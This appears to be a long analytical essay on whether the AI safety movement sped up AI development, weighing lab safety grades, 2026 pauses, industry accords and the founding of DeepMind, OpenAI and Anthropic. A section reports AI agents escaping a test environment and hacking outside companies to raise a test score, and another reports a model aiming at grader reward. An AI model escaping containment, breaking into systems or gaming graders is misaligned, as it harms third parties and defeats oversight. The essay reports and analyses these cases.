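The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI catastrophe, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses people.

The order fits the view that companies with roots in the safety movement take more care, although xAI fits less well, since Musk also says he fears AI. But the panel works mainly from public documents and a questionnaire, which favors companies that write a lot about safety. The institute is also close to the movement it is in effect grading. Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Nor can the difference between a C+ and a D be converted into points of risk, so we can't use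 the grades to judge whether Anthropic is ten points safer than an ordinary lab, as case A required.

### AI that broke into other companies

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios reported that the agents had then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

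The two companies' failures differed. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. In at least one of Anthropic's cases, the models did damage after people misconfigured an outside contractor's test environment, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests.

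Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. These models were also in tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and the safety movement has long asked for such tests. Without the movement, there might have been fewer of them, and the same abilities might have been discovered later, in products people were already using.

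Both companies tightened their controls afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The engineers could return to their old jobs only after their teams met set security goals.

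### Restraint, with and without an accident

Both companies also slowed some of their work in 2026. The table separates delays that followed an accident from those that didn't, because any company whose product breaks into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to slow down.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | After an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | No |
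| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Yes |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training, for several weeks | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, after poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No |

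The August and September pauses are roughly what one would expect from a car maker that finds a fault in its brakes. They show that the companies respond to danger once it has embarrassed them. Ordinary commercial caution probably did more to cause the pauses than the safety movement did, though people from the movement who work at the companies may have made the pauses longer.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better sign, because the model had not yet hurt anybody. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had called off the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after that report. If it used those weeks to fix the problem, this is what a working safety test should lead to. But thezvi tried the new model and said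 that it too "seems pretty misaligned to me", in particular because it aims for what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wants. That is one user's impression, and OpenAI's Altman admitted only that the models needed more work to be nice to use.

Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to explain by accidents or bad tests. Amodei said that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safe. The company had also begun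 waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

Critics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October that the delay was a business risk. Fable 5.2 also went on sale ten days before Anthropic's shares. The delay was probably real, since a false statement to investors carries legal penalties, but only the company decides when it ends.

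WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay itself, though they at least didn't treat it as a disaster. If customers and investors reward a company for looking careful, competition can produce some restraint even when no one is acting out of conscience.

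Faster research also makes up for the lost time. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, even if all of the company's research had stopped for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that holding back weakened their competitive position. Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company's September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that a company acting alone can't tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anthropic says it lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos. Both companies say their rivals used the time to catch up rather than slowing down in return. That is evidence against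 the more hopeful result from Chicago, at least for pauses that competitors learn about late and can't verify.

### Does a careful company pull the others up?

In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's record with an idea he calls the Race to the Top, in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods and compete with it to attract people who care about safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

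This is a plausible way for a safety-minded company to lower the pressure on everyone, and the spread of scaling policies after 2023 is consistent with it. A more recent example is Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, which OpenAI soon matched with its own promise. But thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators quite that much access, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

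Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but he concedes the main objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. thezvi replies that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that if its best practices are still far from good enough, the world gains little from the extra speed. Amodei also says that a company in second place can raise other companies' standards to some extent. If so, staying near the frontier is easier to defend than leading it.

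Commercial pressure continued while the companies argued for restraint. Three of them released new flagship models within ten days in November. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the model it replaced, and Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of the month. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. It warned its new shareholders that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors, and they may object if that happens.

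### From one company's pause to a common one

Until 2026, the companies had mostly discussed slowing down as something each might do alone. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

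In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all frontier development deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, including ways for each side to check on the other, but they didn't ask for a slowdown. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT, also signed, and added that he would like the companies to start designing such arrangements before the government gets involved.

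Altman later said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was partly a company position as well as a protest from below. The safety movement had been making the letter's argument since at least 2022, when Grace argued for slowing AI down. But the letter would probably have drawn far fewer signatures without the summer's advances in AI. The AI's behaviour persuaded people to listen to the movement's explanation and proposal.

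On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Four days later, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

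The first formal result came on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalty for breaking the commitments.

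The Accord also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model of racing labs, it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more into safety. But even if every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule on research. These figures are illustrative, as before, but they suggest that a signature on the Accord is weak evidence that competitive pressure has fallen.

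### Who would set the speed limit?

The proposals of 30 November address speed in different ways. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He would also make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The wait is meant to break the loop in which each AI speeds up the creation of its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the proposed delay is about as long as the current gap between major versions.

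Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Pachocki has acknowledged that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

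So the companies now disagree mainly about who should decide. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between laboratories, and Anthropic's relies on law. Amodei argues that only law can make every company comply, and the pauses that rivals used to catch up support his argument.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. He says audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. That is a fair reason to suspect this part of the plan, because companies that cared only about profit might ask for the same thing. Regulatory capture explains the waiting period less well, since that would fall on the most advanced models, which large companies make. But a rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve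 their ranking, and Anthropic was at or near the top when Amodei proposed it.

He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a view many in the safety movement reject. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he thinks AI can be built safely. Only the first reason is about competition, so if he means the other two, Anthropic would not support a full stop even if every rival agreed to one. He does say the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Some of his own staff want to go further than he does. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

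By the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, none of this had become law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal by California officials for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories, and a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER ACT, which treats self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk.

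CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the Accord met officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date. None of the deadlines requires a company to develop its next model more slowly.

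## Four decisions judged on all three effects

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead AI development partly because of what a few people did between 2010 and 2021. They introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, warned the public about superintelligence, started OpenAI and then left it to form Anthropic. Nobody has measured the effects of these decisions, so any estimates of their size are rough.

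### Early money for DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco about machine superintelligence. It was organised by the group now called MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that such machines could kill everyone, had helped found the group. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

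Thiel, who wrote the largest early cheque, wanted AI sooner. He had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that superintelligence would take too long. Tallinn was worried about safety and wanted to keep an eye on the company, but his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%. So the movement supplied a meeting and a little of the later money.

Without that cheque, Hassabis would probably have kept looking for an investor, because he had been planning a career in AI since he was about 20. It's less clear how long he would have needed to find one. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash in 2013 and didn't need to sell. But Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography, describes Hassabis struggling to persuade Thiel's firm of DeepMind's importance. He was "fed up with scrambling around" and decided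 to go to Google for its computers. If he had failed to find an investor in 2010, he might have started later or gone to Google sooner.

Suppose that without the early money DeepMind would have started a year later, and that it was responsible for a tenth of the field's progress in those years. The money then put the field about five weeks ahead, or about two weeks if the field later makes up as much lost time as Christiano expects. A much larger effect is hard to defend, because Google started its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and the image-recognition result that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 came from the University of Toronto.

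The effect on competitive pressure came later, because DeepMind had almost no competitors to alarm in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Fortune reports that Hassabis chose Google over a higher offer from Meta, and that the sale inspired Musk and Altman to join forces. DeepMind's success thus helped to create a competitor, OpenAI, in 2015.

The sale also put people who took the dangers of AGI seriously in charge of much of Google's research. They tried to keep that control by contract. Hodson reports an agreement that gave control of any AGI DeepMind built to an Ethics Board that included all three founders. The agreement probably didn't protect their control as they had hoped. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. But Google put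 Hassabis in charge of the merged laboratory, so his early funding probably still gave Google's AI a more careful leader than it would otherwise have had.

### A counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk wanted an open-source nonprofit that would balance Google's power. Fortune (2023) reports that he and Hassabis competed to recruit Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Musk won, and Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist.

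Safety was part of the plan for OpenAI from the start. In Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby says the founders' early talks were all about how to be safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing". Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports Kokotajlo's claim that Hassabis planned to become an "AGI dictator". Emails from the lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders also feared this, but they aren't evidence that Hassabis planned it.

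Without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and many of his colleagues would have worked there, at DeepMind or in universities. The founding therefore mostly redistributed existing researchers. OpenAI brought transformative AI forward mainly through its later work, scaling up language models and releasing one to the public. Google had invented the transformer and had its own chatbot, so it could have done both. How much time OpenAI saved depends on how long Google would have waited. If OpenAI had put the field two years ahead by 2023, and half to two-thirds of that lead later disappears, transformative AI arrives 8 to 12 months sooner.

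OpenAI more clearly raised the competitive pressure. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, quotes his judgement that once consumers took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

Yudkowsky rejects both the reason for founding OpenAI and the result. He said it was "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", because the problem was that nobody knew how to build AI, not that secret elites might get it. If he is right, the founders lost time and added competition in 2015 without any worthwhile effect on who leads. One LessWrong commenter was happier with the outcome. They had expected AGI to come from the finance industry or from companies that didn't care about the risks, and thought DeepMind and OpenAI were clearly better.

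### When the counterweight changed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to push it towards early releases. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline of its dispute with Musk, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer they and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and the others refused. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that his terms could let him become the dictator.

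The remaining leaders tried other safeguards. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Open Philanthropy, which had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, got a board seat for Karnofsky. But in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee, recalls that in 2019 he was a strong "No" on commercialisation because he feared how the incentives would affect the company and the safety of AGI.

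By the end of 2022, OpenAI was less cautious than Google about when to release a chatbot. It launched ChatGPT while Google was still keeping LaMDA from most of the public. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to stop him but couldn't use it. The following May, Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

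So the leader effect of founding OpenAI can change sign depending on when one measures it. Suppose OpenAI has a one-in-three chance of leading when companies build the dangerous systems, and Google would lead otherwise. Suppose also that a year lost before the takeoff adds 1.5 points of risk. The percentages are invented, as in case A.

| If OpenAI leads, compared with Google | Leader effect | Effect of arriving a year earlier | Total before pressure |
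|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points safer, as its founders hoped | −3.3 points | +1.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Equally safe | 0 | +1.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 5 points more dangerous | +1.7 points | +1.5 points | +3.2 points |

Achiam would dispute the bottom row. In November 2023 he called Altman's safety record "far from perfect" but "way better than most alternatives", and disclosed a financial interest in the company. The Future of Life Institute's graders put OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind in 2025, and OpenAI was cautious in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The effect may therefore have changed sign by 2022 and changed back since. The outcome depends on how careful OpenAI is when the dangerous systems arrive, which nobody knows yet.

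The change resulted partly from the founders' decision to compete with Google. A small nonprofit can't do that without enormous amounts of money, and investors who supply it expect something in return. One reader of the released emails found each step towards investors reasonable at the time, because without more computing power OpenAI would have become irrelevant. But the need for that computing power, and for investors to pay for it, came from the decision to compete with Google.

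### The split that formed Anthropic

Amodei has said he left OpenAI because it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but much of the money came from outside AI. Tallinn led a first round of $124 million in 2021. A second round, of $580 million in 2022, came mostly from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of the movement's largest donors. The founding was therefore partly a split from OpenAI and partly a new lab.

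Without the split, most of the founders would most likely have stayed at OpenAI for longer, where they might have made it more careful. Defenders of the split tend to leave this out. Under Case B's assumptions, the half that stayed behind was no more dangerous than before, and just as likely to arrive first as the careful half. If losing its most careful people had made the remaining half 15 points more dangerous, that would have cancelled the whole benefit of the split. An increase of 5 points would have cancelled a third of it.

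The effect on the date was probably close to zero in 2021 and grew as Anthropic attracted money and customers. It may have reached three to five months, as Simeon guessed, though Karnofsky doubted that estimate.

*Book review* reports an account from Mallaby's biography that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic did have a similar model but was holding it back. If this account is right, Anthropic acted as a careful lab should and still helped to start the race, because OpenAI didn't know it was waiting. The rumour may have moved the launch by only a few months, and the account is second-hand. In the other direction, Anthropic's scaling policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish their own.

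The case for a good leader effect is stronger here than for OpenAI, because Anthropic is often in front and its delay in November 2026 was not a response to an accident. Anthropic also needs less of a safety advantage than the careful lab in case A, because that lab's victory meant the world lost more than six years, while Anthropic's rivals are only weeks or months behind. If Anthropic's existence shortened the time before the takeoff by three months, that added about 0.4 points of risk. With a one-in-three chance of leading, Anthropic would have to be only a little over one point safer than its rivals to make up for the lost time, not counting the effect of competitive pressure. If the three months were lost from the takeoff period instead, the required advantage would be many times as large.

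Anthropic has changed too. In 2023 it wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and a year later it released the model that overtook GPT-4. It has also dropped its pledge to pause. Neither change proves Anthropic is now less careful than its rivals, but OpenAI's history is a reason to check again after each change.

### Public warnings from 2014 on

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. That October Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He had put $5 million into DeepMind the year before, according to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning in December. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people later signed its open letter asking for research to make AI safe and beneficial.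 The organisers wanted researchers to start on the problem while there was still time.

These warnings can't be blamed for DeepMind, which Google bought six months before Bostrom's book came out. They are much more closely connected to OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book. He announced OpenAI that December. Yudkowsky traces OpenAI to a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that he cried alone at night after hearing that OpenAI had been created.

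Without the warnings, Musk and Altman might not have started a laboratory in 2015. Deep learning would still have attracted money, because it worked. Most of the field hardly noticed the warnings. One sceptic recalled a well-read doctoral student asking in 2022 what alignment was. The warnings had a large effect on the date only because a few of the people they convinced were rich or very good at machine learning. Grace observed in 2022 that many safety people had gone to work on AI capabilities, and that some were running the organisations.

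The effects after 2022 may be the opposite. The arguments that led Altman to start a competitor in 2015 later helped to persuade employees of several companies to ask for ways to slow down together. If that produces a common limit on speed, the warnings that first raised the competitive pressure will later have lowered it. Most of the people who now work on AI safety also joined the field because of these warnings, and their research can lower the risk without changing the date, the pressure or who leads.

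### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

Critics often support the charge of acceleration with a remark Altman made on Twitter on 3 February 2023. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI Researcher?* (2023) reproduces it. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody respectable talked about AGI, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

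Altman added in a follow-up that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* suggests that Altman may have been trolling a man who thinks AGI will kill everyone. But Altman also gave a serious reason, which people who quote the remark usually leave out. He thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and the takeoff was slow. He was praising an earlier date because he thought it would leave less room for sudden progress later. Yudkowsky's critics quote the same sentence against him.

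When Altman says Yudkowsky helped "accelerate" AGI, he is making a claim about the date, and his three reasons support it unevenly. Getting people interested in AGI brings it closer if they would otherwise have done something else. Helping DeepMind raise money probably brought it forward by weeks. The decision to start OpenAI may have brought it forward by months, but it also changed how hard companies compete and who leads. Altman didn't mention either of those effects or say what would have happened without Yudkowsky.

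Altman is a reliable source on what influenced him, but less so on DeepMind's funding, which owed a lot to Hassabis's own persistence. "More than anyone else" is hard to believe, since it puts Yudkowsky ahead of Altman himself and the inventors of the transformer. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. His influence on Altman seems to have come mostly through his writing and other people. Yudkowsky thought the decision he had helped to influence was a disaster.

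### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Date | Pressure | Leader | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early money for DeepMind | Earlier by weeks | Little at first, then higher once it provoked OpenAI | Probably safer | Low, since nobody knows how soon Hassabis would have found other money |
| Founding OpenAI | Earlier by months, perhaps a year | Much higher | Safer in 2015, less safe by 2022, unclear now | Moderate for date and pressure, low for leader |
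| Forming Anthropic | Earlier by weeks or a few months | Higher for product releases, lower for safety standards | Probably safer | Moderate for date, low for the rest |
| Public warnings from 2014 | Earlier through OpenAI, possibly later since 2023 | Higher at first, possibly lower since 2023 | Probably safer | Low |
| RLHF | Earlier by days, or by weeks if ChatGPT depended on it | Somewhat higher | Little change, because every company uses it | Moderate |

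An earlier date and more competitive pressure count as harms here, although Altman would dispute that an earlier date is one. The DeepMind and Anthropic rows both show harm from an earlier date and a benefit in who leads, so a critic and a defender can each be right about one effect. The OpenAI row shows harm in both date and pressure, so its defenders have to rely on the effect on who leads, which has switched between benefit and harm at least once. Public warnings had different effects before and after 2022, so some columns in that row show both harm and benefit. The three effects of RLHF hardly conflict, but the table omits its main benefit, which is that models do more of what people want.

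The rows can't be added up. The warnings and DeepMind's sale both helped cause OpenAI's founding, and Anthropic came out of OpenAI. If each decision gets full credit for everything that followed it, the same months are counted three or four times.

### "It was only a few days, so it did no harm"

This argument considers only the date, and it fails even on that effect. At case A's figure of 1.5 percentage points of risk a year, losing one day adds about 0.004 points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is about 330,000 expected deaths, before subtracting any lives that earlier AI might save. If one researcher's work lost only a few days, that is a good reason to think it did little harm compared with the whole problem, and that its benefits could easily be larger.

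A small effect on the date of AGI also doesn't imply a small effect on competitive pressure. ChatGPT's launch may have brought AGI only a week or two closer, but it led Google to create a faster review for AI products. Anyone defending the launch has to account for that faster review separately.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The answer depends on when someone else would have scaled up language models, which might have been in 2021 or in 2030. Even a very valuable discovery can go undeveloped for years, and Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

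If someone else would soon have done the same thing, a decision has little effect on the date, but it may still have a large effect on the competitive pressure and on who leads. Altman argued in a 2015 email that AI was coming anyway, so the only question was whether Google should be first. Even if he was right that it was coming, starting a second laboratory made Google hurry.

One of Christiano's critics noticed that the excuse also limits what a team using it can claim, because work that makes no difference does no good either. To claim some good, the team has to say that its replacement would have been worse, and its defence then depends on the leader effect.

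### "We are the careful ones, so our entry helps"

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with founders who feared what AI might do, and Mallaby points out that each started with the idea of being safer. Each may have been right about its predecessors, but the result was four competitors that gave one another reason to hurry. The argument for starting a safer laboratory is only about the leader effect. It leaves out the time lost and the added pressure, and it assumes that the newcomer will both take the lead and stay careful.

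A careful team can sometimes do more good by working on safety than by trying to win. In one of Grace's worked examples, the team's rival puts no effort into safety. An AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. If the careful team puts everything into safety, its chance of arriving first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work also helps its rival. On these numbers, the team should put everything into safety, because getting the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

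Grace has little confidence in her own model, and its result depends on the numbers put into it. In the model, entering the race would be the better choice if rivals ignored outside research, or if only a frontier developer could do useful research. A careful founder needs to defend those claims with more than good intentions.

### "AI came sooner, so the movement did net harm"

If the movement brought transformative AI 12 to 18 months closer, all of it cut from the period before the takeoff, then by case A's figure it added 1.5 to 2.3 points of risk. To do net good, it had to lower the risk by more than that through safety research, more careful companies and better policy, after allowing for any extra competitive pressure. That wouldn't be hard if Greenblatt is roughly right about how much a serious safety effort lowers the risk of an AI takeover. Some of that effort would have existed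 without the movement, but probably not all of it.

The bar would be far higher if the movement also shortened the takeoff, and impossible to meet if MIRI is right that present methods can't make superintelligence safe. So the total effect depends more on which months the movement took away, and on whether safety work succeeds, than on the number of months.

### "More companies means more racing"

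History only partly supports the claim that new competitors add pressure. OpenAI's arrival mattered a great deal because it gave DeepMind a serious rival, but Google barely reacted when Meta and Character.AI released chatbots in 2022. A newcomer adds pressure when others expect it to overtake them or take their customers. In Polborn's model, only the second competitor does any damage.

Competition can also intensify as the number of developers falls. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, turning two laboratories into one, with the stated aim of speeding up its progress. Companies may also race to limit the number of competitors. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that a move would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Two months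 later ChatGPT had the opposite effect, and investors began looking for the next OpenAI.

Even when an extra company raises the competitive pressure, the number of companies isn't enough to decide whether it should exist. It may have hired its engineers from a more reckless rival, and then the date would hardly change and a worse leader would be less likely.
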